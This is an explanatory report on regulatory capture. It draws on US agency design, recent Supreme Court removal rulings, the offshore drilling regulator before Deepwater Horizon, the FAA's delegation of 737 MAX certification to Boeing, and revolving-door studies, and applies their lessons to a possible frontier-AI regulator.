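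The political scientists Carl Dahlström, Mihály Fazekas and David Lewis examined federal contracts from 2003 to 2015 for signs that agencies favoured politically connected firms. Contracts without real competition were most common in the executive departments, especially in offices close to political appointees. When the White House changed parties, turnover among the winning firms was higher in the more politicised agencies.

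Their result supports insulation only as protection against favours that pass through politicians. Buying goods also differs from regulating, because a contract that goes to a well-connected firm gives its competitors a reason to complain, while a weak safety rule can benefit every firm in the industry.

### No single feature makes an agency independent

Courts and scholars long sorted federal agencies into independent ones and executive ones. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, searched the statutes for seven features that might mark the difference:

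- protection from dismissal
- a fixed term
- leadership by several members
- a limit on seats for any one party
- the power to go to court without the Justice Department
- the right to send budgets and comments straight to Congress
- the power to decide cases

They found no feature that every supposedly independent agency has, not even protection from dismissal. The statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, don't include it, although for decades presidents and courts mostly acted as if they did. Selin, who recorded 50 features at 321 agencies, also found six bureaus inside ordinary departments whose members do have this protection.

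Datla and Revesz conclude that agencies lie on a spectrum of independence from the president, and that the line between independent and ordinary agencies is even less clear in practice. A president picks the commissioners and can influence them in many informal ways, while overruling the head of an ordinary department can do the president serious political damage. Selin separates limits on who may lead an agency from limits on who may review its decisions. An agency can have one without the other, so a commission whose members have completely secure jobs may still have to send its budget and draft rules to the White House for approval.

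This matters for capture because each feature deals with a particular kind of pressure. Rachel Barkow, the legal scholar whose list of design choices came up earlier, argues in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers have concentrated on the wrong ones. She is concerned with fields such as consumer protection, where organised and well-funded groups press on one side and hardly anyone presses on the other. Protection from dismissal does little there because it leaves the industry's other channels open, including the congressional committees that decide the agency's budget. According to a review of her article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, many agencies with all the usual protections still give in to industry pressure.

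### Barkow's equalising factors

Barkow proposes five further features, which she calls equalising factors because they offset the weakness of the public's side. The first is **money**. Legislators friendly to an industry can punish its regulator by cutting its funds, so Barkow favours guaranteed income, or at least the right to ask Congress for money without going through the White House. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This protects its funding from Congress, but the bureau's own leader can still refuse the money. In 2020 the Supreme Court gave the president the power to dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting director, declined to take the next payment.

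**Staffing rules** can require an agency's leaders to have relevant expertise and limit the jobs they may take afterwards. Selin cites a board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. Its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety and may not have a significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy or its contractors. A similar rule for frontier AI would remove an obvious conflict of interest. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for a developer or own shares in one, so a strict rule could leave few candidates.

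Barkow also recommends sharing authority with other federal agencies. An industry that has won over one regulator then has to win over another, and the agency that writes the rules can leave some of the enforcement to a second one. But each agency may leave the work to the other.

**The states** can play the same part. Their regulators and attorneys general work in a different political environment, so an industry that dominates Washington may have less influence in Albany or Sacramento. This depends on Congress leaving the states free to act.

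Barkow's remaining factor is **information and a public voice**. An agency that can gather and publish its own data, testify to Congress and argue its own cases in court can tell the public about a problem without anyone's permission. It can also recruit allies, for instance by giving advocacy groups a formal role. Of the five factors, this one does most to draw public attention to an issue. For AI, it would matter most where the agency could test models itself, since otherwise it could publish only what developers chose to send it.

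Barkow's main evidence is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which relied on the traditional protections. The Jotwell review calls the commission notoriously ineffective. Barkow contrasts it with the financial bureau, which has several of the equalising factors. The bureau was brand new when she wrote, so the comparison was partly a prediction. The commission's failures may also have other causes. Government auditors found in 2009 that competing priorities and a lack of resources were holding it back, though industry pressure on Congress can keep an agency's budget small.

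### Detecting capture that has already happened

Barkow's advice suits a legislature designing a new agency. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley 2010), a reply to her article, asks what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured. Congress could rebuild it as Barkow recommends, but voters seldom notice how an agency is organised, so a legislator who tried would earn few votes and anger a powerful industry. Bagley thinks reformers lack good information about the capture and the political will to act on it.

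The information needed to show capture is hard to get. In September 2010, a gas pipeline exploded in California and killed several people, and critics blamed the federal pipeline safety agency. Pipeline accidents had killed 60 people and injured 230 in five years. The industry might have captured the agency, which few people had heard of. But Bagley points out that the agency might also have lacked legal powers, money or competent staff, or that preventing every explosion might have cost too much. The agency also left pipelines within a single state to state regulators, and the industry might have captured those instead. To find out whether capture was to blame, an investigator would need much the same proof that Carpenter and Moss demand.

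Bagley thinks no existing body is well placed to do this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, usually starts work at the request of a congressional committee, and industry may be exerting its influence through that committee's members. Most large agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with wide access to files and staff. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, inspectors general had reported improper contacts between oil companies and the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator. But their main task is to find fraud and waste. Bagley called their independence fierce, but it depends on the president, who dismissed more than a dozen of them at once in January 2025.

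He therefore proposes a separate body inside the executive branch that would investigate and report on capture at any agency, including the independent ones. The body would have no power to change anything itself, so Congress would also need procedures that forced lawmakers to respond to its reports. Its weakness is that it would sit inside the executive branch, where a president whose own allies or donors had captured an agency could appoint someone who would not investigate.

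### The Supreme Court ends protection from dismissal

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds the statute required. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

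Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot be responsible for officials without being able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. In his view, these are all exercises of executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss them.

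The 1935 case shows how insulation can help an industry. William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, joined the FTC in 1925. Justice Gorsuch's concurring opinion cites a historian's finding that Humphrey had close connections with timber interests in the north-west, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933 because Roosevelt wanted a commissioner more sympathetic to the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. After Humphrey died, the Court ruled the dismissal unlawful, which meant that a commissioner with industry ties had been entitled to stay in office after voters chose a president with the opposite policy. His ties do not prove that he did the timber companies any favours.

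Roberts also disputed that the commissions had ever been free of politics. He wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to make it more obedient to Congress. If he is right, protection from dismissal shifted the industry's political influence from the White House to congressional committees, which fits the railways' success in Congress.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A limit on one party's seats means little if the president can dismiss every member of the other party, as does a seven-year term if he can end it at any time. She warned that presidents could use the agencies against their enemies and to favour allies. Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but shared some of this concern. He suggested that a company that has fallen out with the president might survive an investigation by one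 agency, but not a series of actions by several agencies that the president now directs.

Such a system could make regulators harsher towards some firms and softer towards others, depending on each firm's relations with the White House. It also undermines the benefit of a strict agency head in Tai's model, because a firm that can appeal to a more lenient president has less reason to do the extra testing.

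The majority presents the ruling as a gain for voters, who will know whom to blame for bad regulation and can vote that person out. Besley and Coate's argument about governors applies more strongly to presidents, because a vote for president covers war, taxes and immigration as well as dozens of regulators. A president in a second term also cannot run again.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

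On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court voted five to four to let her stay while her case continued, because the president had not given her the notice and hearing that the law requires. It has not decided whether the allegations would justify her removal.

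The Court also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal, which the government had not challenged. The majority relied on history, seeing the Federal Reserve as the successor to two early national banks. The first Congress created one in 1791 whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and a second bank later had similar independence. Justice Barrett, dissenting, found the decision in serious tension with *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception, and that the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding era when it considers other agencies. An AI regulator would have great difficulty finding such a precedent.

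### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The imagined AI authority, whose members a minister could remove only for misconduct, would almost certainly be unconstitutional as a US federal agency if it wrote binding rules, fined developers or took them to court.

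Congress might still be able to insulate a body that only investigates and reports, such as an institute that tests AI models and publishes the results, while a separate agency under the president makes and enforces the rules. The majority opinion allows that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and cites an earlier case that treated investigating and informing as work of that kind. This arrangement would keep Barkow's information factor and might also suit Bagley's body for detecting capture, if Congress placed it outside the executive branch. Its legality is uncertain, however, because Sotomayor's list of the agencies likely to lose their independence includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. The Court also has not said whether a body could force a developer to hand over a model and still count as merely informing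 Congress.

The ruling also left open whether senior officials whom an agency's head appoints keep the protections that Congress has given them. These officials could include an AI agency's chief scientist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called the opinion's language exceptionally broad and noted that it makes no exception for ordinary civil servants.

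Congress can also make an agency harder for one party to control without protecting its members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more than a simple majority for decisions, or a minimum number of members present. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, the president's party may hold three, and every decision needs four votes. The three members from the president's party could not weaken a rule by themselves. But if the president dismissed the other two and left their seats empty, the commission could not decide anything.

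An empty commission would help the industry if developers may release a model unless the commission objects. If they need its approval first, they will want the president to fill the seats.

Another approach is to give the regulator less discretion. The AEI article on independent regulation recommends more specific laws, stronger disclosure duties and rules that nobody can change for a set period. A statute could require outside testing of every frontier model, so that neither the agency nor the president could waive it. Because AI changes faster than Congress legislates, such rules could become outdated, but giving each one an expiry date would limit the damage.

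Most of Barkow's factors survive the ruling, because the Court did not rule on guaranteed funding, limits on later employment or enforcement by the states. Sharing authority among federal agencies is now less useful, since the same president can dismiss the heads of nearly all of them. The states now matter more, because the decision rests on the US president's powers and does not stop a state from protecting its own regulators from dismissal.

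Gorsuch points out that mistakes are hard to correct later. Congress can hand over power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep that power will veto any bill to take it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A Congress that expects this may give an AI agency less power in the first place. It could also set the agency's powers to expire unless Congress voted to renew them.

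## Offshore drilling and aircraft certification: agencies answerable to elected politicians

If insulation makes capture easier, agencies close to elected politicians should resist capture better. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore oil drilling until 2010, was part of the Interior Department, and its director worked for a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss at any time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, is part of the Transportation Department and has no more protection from the White House. Yet critics cite both as regulators that grew too close to the industries they regulated.

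### Three jobs in one agency

*Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* recounts that Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982 by merging the collection of oil revenue with the oversight of drilling. Bagley told the Senate in 2010 that the agency promoted offshore drilling, collected what oil companies paid for their leases, and policed the safety of their rigs. He argued that an agency with conflicting duties has to put one of them first, and that pressure from the industry leads it to choose the one that suits the industry.

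Politicians can also see the results of some duties more easily than others. They can count revenue every year, but they can't easily see the accidents that better safety prevents. A director who moved ten people from inspections to revenue work could show Congress a gain within months, while a resulting accident might not happen for decades.

On safety, the agency relied heavily on the industry's engineers. *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a rule on controlling undersea pressure that the MMS completed in May 2010. The agency took the wording from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, as it had dozens of times before. The MMS received two favourable comments, one from an industry committee and one from BP. Regulators in many fields borrow technical standards from industry,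 often for good reason, but the comments are more worrying because they suggest that hardly anyone outside the industry was paying attention.

### What the inspector general found

The Interior Department's inspector general investigated the agency several times before 2010. One investigation examined allegations that the head of a revenue programme in Colorado had accepted gifts from oil companies and taken outside work that posed a conflict of interest (Interior Department Office of Inspector General, 2008). Others concerned officials who oversaw drilling in the Gulf of Mexico.

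One of them was Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Between 2004 and 2006 he accepted a fishing trip, two hunting trips and other gifts, together worth about $6,700, from a drilling contractor called Rowan. After one of Rowan's rigs sank in a hurricane, Howard improperly sent the company a letter ordering it to salvage the rig, apparently at Rowan's request. The letter seemed at the time to be important to Rowan's efforts to collect $90 million in insurance. The MMS dismissed Howard in 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. His case comes close to proving capture because it includes gifts, an apparent request and a decision, although the decision was about an insurance claim and had little to do with safety. The case began inside the agency, when Howard's regional director reported the trips.

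The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes gifts from oil and gas companies to safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The companies bought them meals, paid their entry fees for shooting contests, and invited them on hunting and fishing trips. Two inspectors flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane. The district manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Many of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms and had known the companies' staff since childhood, a pattern closer to Kwak's idea of cultural capture than to bribery. One inspector wrote to a friend at an oil company that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He denied ever taking a gift in return for neglecting his duties.

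Another finding concerns an inspector who came from industry and returned to it. He had once worked for Island Operating Company, a contractor that ran platforms, and he recorded 16 violations in 47 inspections of its platforms. In June 2008 he began discussing a job with the company. He inspected its platforms four more times, found no violations, and then went to work there. Four inspections are too few to show that the job talks made him lenient. If each inspection had a one-in-three chance of turning up a violation, all four would be clean by luck about one time in five. He still broke the ethics rules by inspecting a prospective employer without a waiver, regardless of what he found.

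Investigators also checked 556 files for signs that inspectors had let company staff fill in the inspection forms, but could not confirm that this had happened. The gifts seem to have declined sharply after Howard was dismissed in January 2007, more than three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

### Deepwater Horizon and the demand for oil

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while its crew was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and about four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). The biggest earlier US offshore spill, from the tanker Exxon Valdez, was about 250,000 barrels. A national commission blamed "failure of industry management" for the blowout, but the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had done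 little to prevent it. No federal rule then required the pressure test whose results the crew misread on the evening of the explosion, and the MMS had taken less than 90 minutes to approve BP's revised plan for closing the well.

Most accounts explained this laxity as capture. Christopher Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, argues instead that the agency was doing what politicians and the public wanted, which was to produce oil and the revenue it brought in. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports two of his arguments. The first is that the worst misconduct occurred largely in the revenue unit, which worked in a different place from the safety staff and did a different job. The second is that Congress had for years focused on how well the agency collected money and offered little criticism of how it regulated.

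The politics of the time support him. Carrigan recalls in *Reform in Real Time* that Republicans chanted "drill, baby, drill" in 2008, when petrol prices reached a record. Democrats were not much more cautious, and President Obama proposed opening new areas to drilling three weeks before the explosion. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, similarly argues that the MMS issued permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

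The agency's staffing also followed local opinion. A 2010 Interior Department review counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, where many voters depend on the oil industry for work. It counted five inspectors for 23 facilities off the Pacific coast, where a 1969 oil spill had turned many Californians against drilling. That is about 55 facilities per inspector in the Gulf and five in the Pacific. Inspectors can work faster where platforms are close together, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

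The Lake Charles investigation weakens Carrigan's first argument, because the people taking gifts there were safety inspectors. His argument about Congress holds up better, but it doesn't rule out industry influence. Oil companies donate to members of Congress, especially those from the Gulf, and may have created some of the politicians' enthusiasm for drilling. Bagley described a similar difficulty with the Environmental Protection Agency in the 1980s, quoting a remark that it was "not so much captured by industry as donated to it" by President Reagan. If voters, politicians and companies all want more drilling, an agency that obeys the politicians will look the same whether or not the companies have influenced anybody.

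Carrigan interprets lax regulation at the MMS as a result of electoral accountability working, because voters cared about drilling but not about its safety until the explosion. A minister overseeing an AI regulator could face similar incentives if voters valued cheap AI services and had never seen a serious accident.

### Splitting the agency, and merging it again

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split into three bodies, one for leasing, one for safety and one for revenue. Bagley welcomed the split because it gave each body a single mission. The national commission went further and recommended an independent safety agency inside the department, led by a director with a fixed term, to protect safety decisions from politicians who wanted revenue, but Congress did not create it.

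Separating the safety bureau from revenue collection did not by itself make it effective. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The bureau's director still answered to the president's appointees, and the bureau tightened its rules on well control that year under President Obama, then loosened them in 2019 under President Trump.

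Because a secretary had ordered the split, another secretary could undo it. In July 2026 the Interior Department finished merging the leasing and safety bureaus. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists saw this as a reversal of the reforms that followed the disaster. Senior lawmakers had already asked for an investigation, warning that the merger could weaken oversight, Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*.

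Within weeks the department proposed easing safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic. The merger probably did not cause this, since Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, notes that the Trump administration had tried it once before, when the bureaus were still separate. In August, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that Matt Giacona, acting director of the merged Marine Minerals Administration, had resigned to join Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had cemented the Macondo well. His move does not show that he favoured the company in office, but splitting the agency had not stopped officials from leaving for jobs in the industry.

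### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

Until 1996, the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as to police it. Congress removed the duty to promote after an airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. The FAA's failure over Boeing's 737 MAX came two decades later, so a legal conflict between promotion and safety cannot explain it.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers do much of the work on its behalf. The programme is called Organization Designation Authorization. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA (2026) describes Boeing's as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". A new model goes through these steps:

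1. Boeing applies for approval of the design, and the FAA settles which safety rules apply to it.
2. Boeing submits certification plans, each setting out the tests and analyses that will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules.
3. The FAA decides which plans its own engineers will check and which it will leave to Boeing's unit.
4. For the delegated plans, members of the unit check evidence that other Boeing employees have produced, and approve it in the FAA's name.
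5. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design.
6. As each aircraft leaves the factory, either the FAA or Boeing's unit issues an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate.

The FAA used to appoint the individual engineers to whom it delegated certification work, and they dealt directly with its staff. In 2003 Congress told the agency to certify whole organisations instead, and by 2009 Boeing was choosing and managing the people who checked its work. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff to oversee a unit of about 1,500. The agency also did not keep the most important work on the MAX for itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

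Supporters of delegation could point out that US passenger airlines had only one accident death between early 2009 and late 2018, while Boeing and other manufacturers were doing much of the FAA's work. In October 2018, after lobbying by the industry, Congress passed a law pushing the agency to delegate more, and later that month a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

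The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots had to work out what was happening and switch off the motor that moved the tail. The Lion Air crew did not do so in time. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off but could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

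After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had kept important information from the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it to the agency. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and some FAA staff did not know this when the agency agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual.

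Boeing had a financial reason to conceal MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without costly simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million an aircraft if that training proved necessary. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need.

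The committee also found signs of pressure inside the unit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees were supposed to judge Boeing's designs as a government inspector would, but their pay and promotion depended on Boeing.

Deception alone is not capture, because an agency that a company has misled may still be trying to serve the public. The MAX shows how dangerous it is for even an honest regulator to depend on a company for information. Other findings come closer to capture. FAA managers accepted Boeing's design for the MAX's rudder cables even though more than a dozen of the agency's experts wanted the cables better protected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an unmodified MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over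 its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

After the second crash, political control gave both Boeing and the public a way to influence the decision to ground the MAX. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries followed. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to argue that it was safe, but a day later, on 13 March, Trump announced that the US would ground it. By then, public anger outweighed Boeing's influence, but nobody outside the industry had lobbied about MCAS while the FAA was certifying it.

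### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened its rules. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit individually, and managers outside the unit face fines for interfering with its work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS, and the FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that some employees in Boeing's unit still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

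Congress soon relaxed one requirement of the law, which barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting pilots. Two Boeing MAX models were still awaiting approval that month, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the alerts across the MAX fleet. Congress granted the exemption after news coverage of the crashes had faded, when Boeing stood to lose billions. This doesn't prove that Congress gave in to Boeing, since a different cockpit in each model could also confuse pilots.

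The new rules made certification slower and stricter. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7 in August after almost a decade of review. The agency itself did or directly checked much of the work on flight controls and on how pilots interact with the cockpit. It required changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engine's anti-ice system. It approved the larger 737-10 in October (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

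Boeing has regained the right to approve finished aircraft, the last of the six steps. The FAA had taken this over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production defects. After a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in mid-air in January 2024, the agency capped MAX production at 38 a month. It then renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025 and let the company issue some airworthiness certificates from 29 September, in alternate weeks with government inspectors (FAA, 2025). Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The production cap had risen to 47 a month by then, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

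The FAA justified returning Boeing's inspection powers by saying that the two had inspected in alternate weeks for eight months and produced comparable findings. This was a sensible test, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and had every reason to be careful until it got its powers back. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, while the flaw that caused the crashes was in the design. A regulator that relied on AI developers' testing of their own models would need to keep checking that testing after it had decided to trust them.

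### An investigator that cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the public an independent assessment of the FAA. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it completely from the Transportation Department in 1974, because an investigator may have to blame the department for an accident. Its five members serve five-year terms, and the law limits how many can belong to one party.

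After a crash, the board sends a team to the site and invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to contribute experts. The staff collect evidence, publish most of it and draft a report, and the members vote in public on the probable cause. The board then issues recommendations, which it cannot order anyone to follow. But the Transportation Department has to answer within 90 days, and the board publishes whether it considers the response good enough.

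The National Transportation Safety Board relies on manufacturers' experts, so it has some of the same dependence on companies for information that hurt the FAA. The board can protect itself by complaining in public. In March 2024 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had not given investigators the names of the workers who handled the panel that blew off a 737 MAX. Boeing supplied the names that day. In 2025 the board concluded that Boeing's inadequate training and supervision had caused the accident, and that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

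The board has long said that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. This figure covers airlines, railways, states and others as well as the FAA, and the board decides which responses count. The figure also does not reflect long delays. The board began urging automatic braking systems for trains around 1970, but Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. An agency can also refuse a recommendation for reasons other than capture. For years the FAA has declined to require child seats for infants on aircraft, reasoning that the extra fares would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous.

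The changes to the MAX-7 responded to NTSB recommendations as well as the 2020 law, so the board can affect a design without having any power over the manufacturer. A company also gains less by capturing the board, which issues no licences and writes no safety rules, though the company still has reason to want the blame to fall elsewhere.

The law gave members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the same protection from dismissal as members of the Federal Trade Commission. On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the board's vice chair, in a short email that gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. In March 2026 it dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican, citing reports of drinking on the job and harassment of staff. Inman denied the allegations and called his removal a "political hit job", according to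 Funk (2026), *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*. The Senate had recently confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, to the board. He has useful expertise, but he comes from an industry whose crashes the board investigates.

Brown sued and lost. On 31 October 2026 a federal judge held that under *Trump v. Slaughter* the members exercise executive power, so the law cannot protect them from dismissal. The decision makes it harder to argue that Congress could insulate an AI body that only investigates and reports. But it may not rule that out, because the NTSB also decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked, a power such an AI body would not have.

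The board was also short of members by then. In August its vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced his retirement, which would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived before 2 October (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). The board needs at least three members to make decisions, so one more dismissal would then stop it from voting on the cause of any crash.

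## Bank supervisors and the revolving door

A single career, like that of the offshore drilling chief who left for Halliburton, rarely shows whether the hope of a job changed an official's decisions. Economists have tested this in finance, where people often move between regulators and firms and researchers can match hundreds or thousands of careers to decisions. Banking also allows a rare comparison, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks and the federal supervisors are further from local politics.

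### Lenient for a job, or tough for a job

Critics of the revolving door fear that officials will go easy on a firm in exchange for a later job, which economists call the quid pro quo or rent-seeking account. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas nobody has to propose this exchange because officials can learn that leniency leads to jobs by watching what happens to colleagues.

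The rival account is that firms hire former officials for their expertise. If a law firm wants someone who wins cases, an ambitious official does best by mastering the job and acting tough. Banks may also hire former supervisors because current ones have been strict and the banks need help complying. Economists call versions of this account the human capital hypothesis or regulatory schooling.

These accounts lead to opposite predictions. If officials trade leniency for jobs, those who later leave should be more lenient than colleagues who stay, especially towards the firms that hire them, and a firm that has hired one should face fewer penalties. If firms are paying for skill, those who leave should be stricter, hiring should rise when enforcement is heavy, and a bank should become safer after it hires a former supervisor. Zheng adds in *The revolving door* that officials may favour complicated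 rules because they can later earn a living by explaining them, so an active regulator is not necessarily serving the public.

### Evidence that the leavers were tougher

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs from a professional networking website to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators. Cochrane (2014), an economist who reviewed the work, reports that about 10% of them moved between regulators and the industry each year. Moves in both directions were more common when enforcement was intense. That fits regulatory schooling, since banks under pressure need people who know the rules. But the test compares states and periods, so it would miss an examiner who was lenient to one bank.

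Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size. Neither change followed when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or one from an agency that did not regulate it.

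Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% when a firm announced such a hire, which either account could explain. Shive and Forster found hardly any sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. They could count only penalties that regulators had made public, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private, so they conclude only that any trading of favours was not flagrant.

The most detailed support for the human capital account comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms. In cases that included damages, those who left for law firms won larger amounts than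 their colleagues, and they were no more lenient on other measures.

The toughest SEC lawyers were those who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency. A future employer at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the company's chief executive. Some results were weaker among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, and among those who joined firms with many SEC alumni. Personal contacts are probably worth most to these two groups.

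An SEC lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour could recommend bringing no case, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but did not charge. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would find hard to drop. They reasoned that favours in those cases would have to take the form of softer charges, and found no sign of them. The study did not examine how the SEC writes its rules.

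### Evidence of favours to future employers

Patent examiners provide the clearest evidence of leniency. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million applications at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the examiners who decided them. Most inventors apply through specialist law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them more than the government does. Examiners who left for these firms had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers.

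Firms might have hired examiners who already liked their work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for leniency towards firms that an examiner might merely have hoped to join. Examiners' grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Examiners who left also granted more patents to firms near their old university, an area where many of them ended up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

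An SEC lawyer can impress future employers by winning in court, but a patent examiner probably can't impress them by refusing an application. Examiners decide largely alone, because supervisors approve most junior decisions without much checking. Applicants complain about refusals but not about patents they receive, an imbalance that Leaver's utility commissioners also faced.

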